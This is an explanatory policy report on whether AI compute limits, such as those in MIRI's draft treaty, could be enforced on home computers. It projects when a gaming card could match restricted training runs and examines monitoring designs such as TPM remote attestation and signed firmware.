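# Surveillance needed to enforce AI compute limits on personal computers

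## Compute limits and why they leave personal computers alone today

A compute limit forbids AI training above a stated amount of computation, or allows it only with official approval. Some limits instead cap the number of chips that anyone may keep together without supervision. Governments have enacted a few mild versions. The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Even this treaty targets data centres, and would not send inspectors to check the laptops, games consoles, graphics cards or phones that people keep at home.

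Compute limits exempt personal computers today because building a leading AI model takes far more hardware than any household owns. If that changes, a government that wants to keep its limit will have to decide what to do about computers in people's homes.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on a batch of data, measuring how wrong the output is, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both training and inference consist mainly of multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

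DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues count as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The field measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one such chip. Working at half its rated speed, a single H100 would need about 190 years to train DeepSeek-V3. To train it in two months, a developer would need more than a thousand H100s, joined by very fast links because the chips have to exchange results throughout training.

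Running an AI model takes far less computing power than training it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A government that wants to control who builds such models can therefore look for very large installations, but controlling who uses them is much harder.

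Large installations are also easy to track. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the usual reasons: large collections of chips are detectable, advanced training requires them, chips are easy to count, and the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A regulator can monitor a handful of factories and know roughly how many advanced chips have been made.

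The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that some gaming cards can handle part of the work that data-centre chips do, but that American export controls largely exempt them.

### The limits in law and in the MIRI draft

The limits governments have enacted so far forbid very little. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties above 10^26. A developer who meets these requirements may train a model of any size.

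The MIRI draft is a proposal that no state has adopted. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and supervise medium-sized ones. It defines training broadly, covering a model's first training and any later fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. The last column below gives the time that 16 H100s would need to reach each threshold; the middle figure in that column is derived from the other two.

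| Threshold | Size | Effect | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring | About a week |
| Strict, post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models beyond this amount | About ten weeks |
| Strict | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on any training run beyond this amount | About two years |

Existing models have a separate limit because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall released weights, but a state can still try to stop people from changing them much.

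Alongside the FLOP thresholds stands a cap on hardware. Any connected set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared facility, open to inspectors. The two rules fit together by simple division. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and keeping the chips busy half the time, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second. At that rate 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 takes two years. An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore cross the lower line in secret, but would need unusual patience to reach the upper one. For somebody with a single H100 the same sums give about four months and 32 years. (Rahman argues that training spread over many small sites could weaken the cap, and recommends a limit on memory as well as speed; the draft's text contains one, at 1,280 gigabytes.)

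Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that ordinary people would not exceed by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and nobody would reach that much computing power with "a few old gaming consoles". Enforcement was another reason not to set the limit lower, since a lower one would cover more hardware but be harder to police. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

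The draft does not exempt consumer hardware as a category. Its definition of an AI chip may cover hardware built for other purposes that can be used effectively for AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest. A household's gaming cards fall outside the limits because there are too few of them to add up to 16 H100s. The draft comes slightly closer to individual buyers on sales. States would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster from individual chips, but they would not have to keep a register of every such chip.

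Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book supplies the draft's opening argument, propose a lower limit. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes that individuals should not be allowed to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They argue that a limit that is too high kills everyone, whereas one that is too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, who would be spending at least $270,000 on nine such chips. Scher and colleagues also say that their own cap might have to fall to eight.

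If one accepts the second half of that argument, a limit of eight chips is a small burden, but the same argument would support a limit of four chips or one equally well. The burden looks small only because these chips cost about $30,000 each and hardly anyone owns them. It would be completely different if the same reasoning were applied to the graphics card in a teenager's bedroom.

The public debate over chip regulation has mostly overlooked the difference between data-centre chips and home computers. Critics of Plan A, a proposal under which America and China would both know where all the AI chips are, spoke of an Orwellian dystopia and a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander rejected the charge in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The charge does seem overblown for rules on data-centre chips, since industrial regulators already inspect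 power stations and slaughterhouses, but it would fit rules for home computers much better.

### The weak point

The thresholds count FLOP as a proxy for capability because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. But the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls as researchers find better algorithms and data, by a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. They conclude that the minimum size of cluster inspectors monitor must shrink at the same pace to keep the same assurance about what people can build in secret.

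If the cap starts at 16 H100-equivalents and falls by a factor of three each year, it drops to a single chip in about two and a half years. A cap chosen to spare hobbyists would therefore soon restrict them if algorithms kept improving and the coalition kept its standard of safety. One H100 would not necessarily be dangerous by then, because the starting point is a deliberately cautious guess and the level at which models become catastrophic is unknown.

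Scher and colleagues write that if such trends continue, widespread consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and add that, effective or not, it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly concedes that the period in which AI demands enormous computing power "won't last forever". Some of the strongest supporters of a limit therefore expect it to stop working eventually unless something else changes.

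*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) observed that training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper and more decentralised each year, and so somewhat harder to govern. But they added that as long as bigger runs keep producing better models, the most capable systems will still come from a few rich developers, whom a government can regulate through their chips.

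That reply is fair for rules aimed at the leading developers, but it does little to defend a ban. A ban is meant to keep everyone below some absolute level of danger. If that level stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls, it doesn't help that someone else could build a more capable model. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, accepts that compute-based governance would likely become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

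Personal computers could also come into question if a large developer trained a dangerous model and the weights leaked. Controlling training would no longer help, and the state would have to watch every machine that could run the model. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for monitoring. Modifying a model also takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning at typically less than one percent of the compute of the original training. Home computers might therefore become a concern for running or modifying models some time before they become one for training models from scratch.

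MIRI wants to stop compute requirements from falling, so its draft would restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. According to the draft's commentary, the restrictions might have to cover research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but think it necessary. They also think it feasible, because the people with the relevant skills probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would interview those people and keep track of where they work.

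The draft therefore avoids monitoring computer owners by closely monitoring a much smaller group. This works only if the research ban holds. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which is plausible because a published method can't be withdrawn. He also warns that there may be no clear signal before the point of no return. A state that discovered too late that its research ban had failed would have to choose between the option that Scher and colleagues called undesirable and no limit at all.

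### What research on verification has left out

Specialists in verification have mostly not studied how to enforce compute limits on personal computers. The most systematic study, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements and identifies the size of facility at which each one stops working. It covers only AI accelerators, meaning chips built for AI work. It excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

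Smaller groups of AI accelerators are harder to detect from the outside. Satellites can identify a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling plant. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. A gaming computer under a desk is much harder still to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten's more hopeful results do not apply to personal computers. They judge that inspectors could keep control of known chips even if the threshold fell a long way, because each chip is monitored individually. But this depends on covering only AI accelerators, which excludes the older and general-purpose chips that people have at home, which lack built-in security. Tracking new production would miss machines already sold, and moving all of those into supervised buildings would mean taking them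 from their owners. They acknowledge this gap in their remarks on future work, noting that progress in hardware and in training over slow connections would let the same computation run on consumer GPUs.

Three questions follow, and because no government has tried to enforce a compute limit on personal computers, the evidence on each is indirect.

There are projections of when a home computer could run training that a limit forbids. They extend measured trends in algorithms and chips, so they carry all the uncertainty of those trends.

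Three kinds of evidence help show what monitoring of such machines would work. Engineers have published designs, several of which rely on remote attestation (a signed report that proves what software a device has started). Experimenters have tested whether an observer can tell AI training from other computation. Companies and governments also have a long record of putting comparable controls into devices that other people own, and that record includes how the owners responded.

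Courts have ruled on compulsory monitoring of personal devices for other purposes, and their rulings show what some legal systems consider justified. Philosophers have argued about whether the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation could justify monitoring everybody, and how far the answer depends on whether the monitoring would prevent the catastrophe.

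## Projections of when restricted training could run on personal hardware

Nobody can train a leading AI model on a home computer today. How long this lasts depends on the size of the gap between the computation that the training needs and the computation that a home machine supplies, and on how fast the gap shrinks. If it shrinks by the same factor every year, the waiting time is:

years = ln(compute needed now / compute available at home) / ln(yearly improvement factor)

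Here ln is the natural logarithm. A ninefold gap closes in two years if training gets three times more efficient each year, since 3 × 3 = 9. People disagree widely about which numbers to use in the formula.

### Worked figures for one gaming card

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, performs roughly 2 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, about a fifth of the speed of an H100. Training never uses a chip's full capacity. At an assumed 40 percent of its rated speed, the card would complete about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year.

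About a year is the longest anyone would want to train a model. Rahman calculates that, at today's pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would produce a worse model than a run started later with better methods, newer chips and more money. If a treaty slowed all three trends, he puts the limit at about two years.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is 400 times what the card can do in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the formula gives a wait of ln 400 / ln 3, or about 5.5 years. At a factor of six, the wait is 3.3 years. If a ban on research slowed progress so that a threefold gain took ten years instead of one, the wait would be about 54 years.

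For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of the largest runs of 2025, the gap is a factor of 200,000. Closing it takes about 11 years if it shrinks by a factor of three each year.

Cards get faster too. Rahman estimates that the operations a dollar buys on AI chips grow by a factor of 1.37 a year. That is probably too high for gaming cards, because IAPS found that data-centre chips were improving faster than consumer ones. For a world under the MIRI treaty, he assumes that algorithms improve by 50 percent a year and hardware by 6 percent, figures he chose after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. The treaty aims to stop progress completely, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The table applies his 6 percent to the row for 1.5 and the factor of 1.37 to all the others.

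| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^24 FLOP, better algorithms only | 10^24 FLOP, with better cards | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, better algorithms only | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with better cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 20 | 2 years | 1.8 years | 4 years | 3.7 years |
| Factor of 6 | 3.3 years | 2.8 years | 7 years | 6 years |
| Factor of 3 | 5.5 years | 4.2 years | 11 years | 9 years |
| Factor of 1.5 (treaty) | 15 years | 13 years | 30 years | 26 years |
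| Factor of 1.12 (ten times slower than 3) | 54 years | 14 years | 111 years | 29 years |

The bottom row shows the wait if a research ban slowed algorithmic progress tenfold. It would be 54 years if gaming cards stopped improving, but only 14 years if they kept improving by a factor of 1.37 a year. A state that wanted the full 54 years would also have to stop consumer chips from improving.

Mistakes about the starting point matter less than mistakes about the rate of progress. If progress is a factor of three per year, someone with ten cards instead of one can run the training 2.1 years sooner, and a task ten times larger becomes feasible 2.1 years later. But halving the logarithmic rate of progress doubles the whole wait.

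At the end of the wait, a card that hasn't improved still performs only 2.5 × 10^21 operations a year, but those operations now produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. Such a run would be far below the 10^24 limit, and below even the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft requires developers to report. It would be legal unless the coalition had lowered its thresholds. For one card to perform 10^24 operations in a year, hardware improvements alone would have to close the gap, which would take 19 years at a factor of 1.37 a year.

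The limit is a cautious guess, and anyone can already download models that exceed it, so the date in the second column doesn't mark when home computers become dangerous. If the danger starts at the capability that 10^28 FLOP would produce today, the wait at a factor of three is about 14 years. The formula can't determine when the danger starts, because its most important number is a guess about what kind of AI would be catastrophic.

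Small clusters of data-centre chips reach any given level well before gaming cards do. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets people keep unmonitored can together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, they pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and complete 2 × 10^23 in a year. If training efficiency improves by a factor of three each year, a year-long run on them would match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today in about a year and a half, four years before the single gaming card. A coalition that watched such clusters would therefore have some warning, and would probably debate lowering the cap on H100s long before it had to consider gaming cards.

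### How fast the compute requirement falls

The factor of three comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The paper studied models from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online review revised in February 2026, lists similar estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four in 2025, and a study of falling AI prices estimated about three.

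Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within a generation the training recipe stays the same while the compute varies. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), which is about six.

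That estimate of k depends on only twelve models, four from each generation. The Llama 2 models alone give a yearly factor of about 4. The Llama 3.1 models give about 20, which Ho and colleagues distrust but cannot explain. Their full range is 1 to 50. Under the formula, a gaming card would match today's 10^24 FLOP in a year and a half if the factor is 50, and never if it is 1.

The highest estimates measure a slightly different quantity, which is how quickly the compute other developers need to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which a MIRI researcher posted in December 2025, estimates this using a popular index of AI tests. For each of a series of scores on the index, he picked out the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them.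 Across scores, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 per year and a weighted average of about 60. Taking other evidence into account, he expected a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

There are good reasons not to take the figure of sixty literally. Results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 a year, and one commenter argued that a method with such a spread is unreliable. The commenter also pointed out that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the tests, and that "reasoning" models do well partly by computing for longer when in use, which training compute does not include. The researcher accepted that tuning to the tests was an important limitation, but questioned whether reasoning training differed from other algorithmic progress. The commenter still thought that three was too low for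 catching up. He predicted that a model trained on about 3 × 10^23 FLOP would match a particular DeepSeek model of September 2025 within a year, a thirteenfold reduction in training compute.

Catch-up rates seem right for capabilities that someone has already demonstrated, because developers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a stronger one (distillation). But a ban is mainly meant to prevent capabilities that nobody has reached, and developers pursuing those have no stronger model to learn from. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also allows for the possibility that algorithms progress faster in reducing the compute needed for old capabilities than in creating new ones. So a factor of 20 may well describe how soon home computers could reproduce the best models that existed when a ban began, but it is a poor guide to how soon they could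 surpass those models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Home users can copy a good dataset as easily as a published algorithm if someone releases it, but if companies keep the best data to themselves, home users will not benefit from much of the measured progress.

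### Why a small machine may benefit less

These rates come mostly from companies training on very large clusters. The formula assumes the same rate holds on a gaming card, but there is some evidence that it doesn't.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Developers who kept increasing their compute saw total efficiency gains in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers' algorithms improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware. If a home user's algorithms improve by a factor of 1.37 a year, the same rate as chips, it would take 19 years before they could match a training run that uses 10^24 FLOP today, or about nine and a half if their card improves at that rate too. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the wait is 39 years, or 19 with better cards. The usual assumption that algorithms improve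 by a factor of three a year gives much shorter waits of 5.5 and 11 years, even without better cards.

Ho and colleagues also suggest that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but say they lack the data to test this. The gaming card could perform 10^21 FLOP in about five months, so projections for personal hardware depend on the untested rate at the higher figure.

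Gundlach and colleagues also think that limits on compute make improvements harder to discover. An innovation that helps enormously in a large run may help only modestly in a small one, so researchers who can't do large runs may never notice it. If this is right, a ban on large runs would slow the progress that threatens the ban. This is one of the better arguments that compute limits could last. But it would fail if researchers learned to predict large-scale results from small experiments, or if AI systems took over much of the research, which Ho and colleagues say could accelerate progress.

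Even if the factor of three holds at home, memory may limit training on the card before speed does. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for every parameter in the model, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. With 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, this gives a model with 4.6 billion parameters trained on 91 billion tokens. Ordinary training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, or 73 gigabytes in total, which is more than twice the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090.

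Owners can get around the memory limit by training a smaller model for longer, or by moving data in and out of the card's memory, but both reduce efficiency, which the formula doesn't account for. The problem gets worse if speed grows faster than memory, and chip companies have little reason to prevent that. IAPS notes that manufacturers want businesses to buy expensive data-centre chips, and that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. A gaming card with several times more memory, or a training method that needed much less, would remove the obstacle.

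The amount of data isn't a problem for a single card, since 91 billion tokens fit on an ordinary hard drive, but it is for larger efforts. Rahman assumes that a developer training at 10^26 FLOP has tens of trillions of different tokens, and admits that this is more than anyone has yet collected from the open web. Repeating the same text helps less each time.

The formula counts only the final successful run, but developers make many trial runs to find settings that work. A person whose card needs a year for each run can make only one attempt a year. If the trials together take nine times as much compute as the final run, the wait at a factor of three per year is 2.1 years longer. Published recipes reduce the compute needed for trials, so the projections are more believable for somebody copying a known method than for somebody trying to invent one.

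### Pooling computers over the internet

People could also combine their machines. In the simplest kind of shared training, each participant keeps a copy of the model, works on a different part of the data, and sends the resulting corrections, called gradients, to the others after every batch. This exchange is quick inside a data centre but impractically slow over home broadband. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, with uploads at 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years.

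Participants can reduce the traffic in two main ways, and they can combine them. One is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant works through many batches alone before everybody averages the results. Averaging only once every 500 batches cut the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. The other way is to compress the gradients. Participants can send each number with 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest corrections and save the rest for a later message.

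A large model won't fit on a gaming card, so home users would also have to split the model among many machines. The company Pluralis Research has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way, through a network of volunteers. Splitting a model requires participants to exchange intermediate results as well as gradients, though Pluralis has managed to shrink the intermediate results to as little as a hundredth of their size.

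Quality falls as more machines join a training run. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight reduced quality as much as losing a third of the compute would. If that pattern held for 10,000 participants, a pooled run would need about six times as much compute as a central one to get the same result. A determined group could make up for this by recruiting more people or waiting longer. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit these projects soon, but warns that nobody has tried many of the techniques together or at scale.

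The largest decentralised pre-training runs that Epoch AI lists used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Covenant-72B, which followed in 2026, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and is the largest published run to use DiLoCo.

These figures are not for home computers. Astral Codex Ten points out that the largest successful run used specialised AI chips in different places. Epoch AI does not record which chips each project used. On its list, the volunteer network that trained the Pluralis model comes closest to ordinary people pooling their own machines, and that model had about a tenth as many parameters as Covenant-72B. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using scattered clusters too small to be monitored, but he too assumes data-centre chips. He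 also extrapolates to far larger models and networks from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 participants.

Later stages of training may suit home machines better. In the training that produces reasoning models, most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which participants can do separately, using slightly outdated copies of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. The MIRI draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for such further training, which would take one of today's gaming cards 40 years. If these training methods improve threefold each year, the formula gives a wait of only 3.4 years.

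Since 2020, the largest decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold each year, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up after five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because decentralised projects started from almost nothing and would soon need enormous amounts of hardware, and it does not expect them to catch up this decade.

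One of its comparisons is with Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their personal computers to simulate proteins. The project peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. A training project of that size could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twenty times the MIRI limit. On paper, then, the public already owned enough hardware to break the limit several years ago. The real total would be a good deal lower, because training requires much more communication between machines than protein simulation, which divides into separate pieces. Epoch AI's other comparison, the Bitcoin network, gives 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but that figure comes from converting the network's $30 billion of mining equipment into AI chips of the same value. It reflects what a profitable scheme could pay for more than what people have at home.

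A volunteer project that pools personal computers for training would be hard to hide because it has to advertise for members. The authorities could act against the organisers and the software without inspecting anybody's computer, as long as they could reach the organisers. Pooled training would look more threatening if a network could pay its members well, keep its purpose secret from them, and run on gaming cards with little loss of efficiency, but no project has yet done all three.

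### Stockpiles of gaming cards and the world's phones

The IAPS study of export controls is the best evidence that consumer chips can do serious training. It modelled Chinese buyers collecting as many high-end gaming cards as they could up to 2035, in three scenarios with different levels of investment and US enforcement. A well-resourced effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better enforcement would cut that number to about a third.

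High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that, in practice, data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. It judged that good engineers could manage lesser obstacles, such as driver software, the shape of the cards and licences that forbid using them in data centres.

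The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, which fits the figures used above. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 8,400 years of work for one gaming card, so 100,000 cards could do it in a month, ignoring any efficiency lost when cards work together. IAPS thought that within five years the buyers could also match the compute it expected OpenAI to use for the then-unreleased GPT-5, though they would still fall behind the leading developers.

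The study does not show that households could do the same. Its buyers put their cards in data centres with fast connections, which inspectors could look for as they would any other data centre. But the study does undermine the idea that a government can separate dangerous chips from harmless ones by how they are labelled. Its forecast would be wrong if gaming cards became less suitable for AI, as recent trends suggest they might, or if China made enough chips of its own. IAPS already expected Chinese production to supply at least five times as much computing power as the stockpile.

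The broadest projection comes from Plan A, a proposal for American and Chinese control of AI chips that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the proposal estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in existence, linked together. A government might conceivably enlist that many, but not secretly. Plan A therefore leaves today's phones and laptops alone and concentrates on AI chips. The article reports that the plan expects to trace 98.5 percent of those chips.

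The plan treats growth in consumer hardware as a risk. It suggests stepping in if production is on course to reach about twice its current level. At present rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom caused by AI could make it happen sooner.

Tracking only the amount of hardware seems too lax. The 5 to 10 percent estimate is for a frontier model built with today's methods. If the compute for that capability falls threefold each year, the share of today's devices needed drops to around 0.1 percent after four years, well before consumer hardware has doubled. Plan A would also make companies publish the research behind their new models, which would give a covert project good methods. The estimate is therefore more reliable for the newest frontier models, whose compute requirement rises over time, than for the fixed level of danger that a ban is meant to prevent.

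Still, 0.1 percent of the world's phones and computers is millions of machines, and recruiting them in secret would remain very difficult. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's estimate as substantially uncertain and says the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects. The estimate is most likely to be wrong if computing power is concentrated in a few devices. A high-end gaming card contributes far more than an average phone, so a project that recruited only the owners of powerful cards would need far fewer people than the percentage suggests.

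## Proposed designs for monitoring or limiting personal devices

Engineers and policy researchers have designed several ways to make a chip report what it is doing or block certain operations. Nearly all of these designs are for data centres. Plan A includes measures for consumer hardware, but these apply to manufacturers rather than owners.

A hypothetical gaming PC shows how each design would affect a home user. It has an RTX 5090, and its owner plays games on it for four hours every evening. After moving house in summer, the owner has no internet connection for three weeks but keeps playing. One weekend in autumn, the owner trains a small image model on the PC as a hobby.

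### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a remote party which software it has started. Ordinary software can't provide this proof because a tampered operating system could send the same answer as the genuine one.

The proof therefore starts in hardware, with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) found in most recent PCs. The TPM is a small protected chip or a protected part of the processor, and it serves as the root of trust. It holds a private key that never leaves it, so only the TPM can make signatures with that key. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine TPM.

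A computer starts in stages: first the firmware, then a boot loader, then the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits long, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. The stage sends this fingerprint, called a measurement, to the TPM, which updates a register:

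new = hash(old, measurement)

The register starts at zero. If the three stages have measurements m1, m2 and m3, it ends up holding hash(hash(hash(0, m1), m2), m3). Software can change the register only by adding another measurement, and only a restart resets it to zero. A malicious boot loader can falsify everything recorded after it starts, but the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's fingerprint. To get the register back to the expected value, the boot loader would have to find a measurement that produces it, which would take around 2^256 guesses.

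The report to the outside world then takes three steps:

1. The verifier, a server that belongs to whoever enforces the rule, sends the computer a random number as a challenge.
2. The TPM signs the register's value together with that number. The signed statement is called a quote.
3. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the number is the one it has just sent, and looks up the register's value on a list of approved values.

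The random number stops the owner from recording a quote while the computer complies with the limits and sending it again later. No earlier code measures the first piece of code that runs, so manufacturers have to store it where the owner can't change it.

A valid quote proves which software started, but not what that software then computes. An approved operating system may run an approved copy of Python, a programming language most AI researchers use, and Python will run any training script the owner types in. Even an approved web browser can give a web page access to the graphics card. The operating system could keep measuring every program it opens, but the TPM handles a training script like any other file, and the script's fingerprint doesn't reveal its purpose.

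A state that wanted to enforce a compute limit this way would have to either keep a closed list of permitted programs or inspect what the programs on an open list do. A closed list would have to exclude every tool that runs code the owner has written, which would end programming at home as people know it. Inspection would sometimes give wrong results, because Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can correctly determine what every program will compute.

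Over the year, the gaming PC sends the verifier fingerprints of its firmware and operating system, signed with a private key that is kept in its TPM and identifies the machine. Microsoft updates Windows every month, so the list of approved versions changes at least twelve times a year, and somebody has to add each new version before people install it. Whoever maintains the list decides which software is approved. If the list is open, the hobby project in autumn leaves no trace.

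During the three weeks offline, the verifier receives no quotes and the PC keeps working, because attestation alone doesn't stop it. The owner could spend those weeks training a model under a different operating system, then restart into the approved one and send a valid quote. A TPM counts its restarts and includes the count in the quote, so the verifier could tell that the PC had restarted but not what it had run in between. To close this gap, the state would have to make failing to send quotes an offence, or have the machine stop working without regular approval.

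The owner could also move the graphics card into an old computer that has no TPM, so the card would need its own root of trust. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes this kind of attestation for AI chips. The chip collects information about itself and signs it with its private key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of every chip's public key.

### Firmware that runs only signed code

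A stricter design prevents the device from running software that lacks an approved signature. The manufacturer signs each approved version with a private key and builds the matching public key into the chip. The chip uses the public key to check the signature before running anything. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes a separate component that checks the firmware this way every time the chip starts.

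A signature check alone would still let an owner install an old version that the manufacturer signed before the restrictions existed. To prevent this, Petrie proposes rollback protection, a counter in the chip that can only go up and that sets the oldest version the chip will accept. He points out that if the manufacturer ever releases a version with a security hole, the owner of any chip last updated before that release can exploit the hole indefinitely, because the chip will still accept the faulty version. A data centre's operator can be made to prove that it has updated all its chips past that version, but there will always be many home computers whose owners haven't updated them for years.

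The effect on the gaming PC depends on how much of its software needs a signature. If only the firmware needs one, the owner will hardly notice, but can still train any model the card can handle. If every program needs one, someone has to approve every game, game mod and student programming exercise. Games also ship their graphics programs partly compiled, and the card's driver finishes compiling them on the owner's machine. The signature would have to cover the partly compiled version, and the chip would have to rely on the driver to finish it faithfully.

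In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares chip-level limits on AI to the security features in modern phones. Millions of people put up with phones and games consoles that run only signed software, but the law doesn't require this restriction, and anyone who dislikes it can buy an ordinary computer. A rule covering all powerful computers would remove that alternative.

Under this design, the gaming PC sends no reports during the year. It blocks unsigned programs even when offline, because the public key for checking signatures is stored in its chip. In autumn, the hobbyist must either use an approved training program, with whatever limits it contains, or apply for a signature. If the authority withdraws a program's approval during the summer, the PC will keep running that program until its next update.

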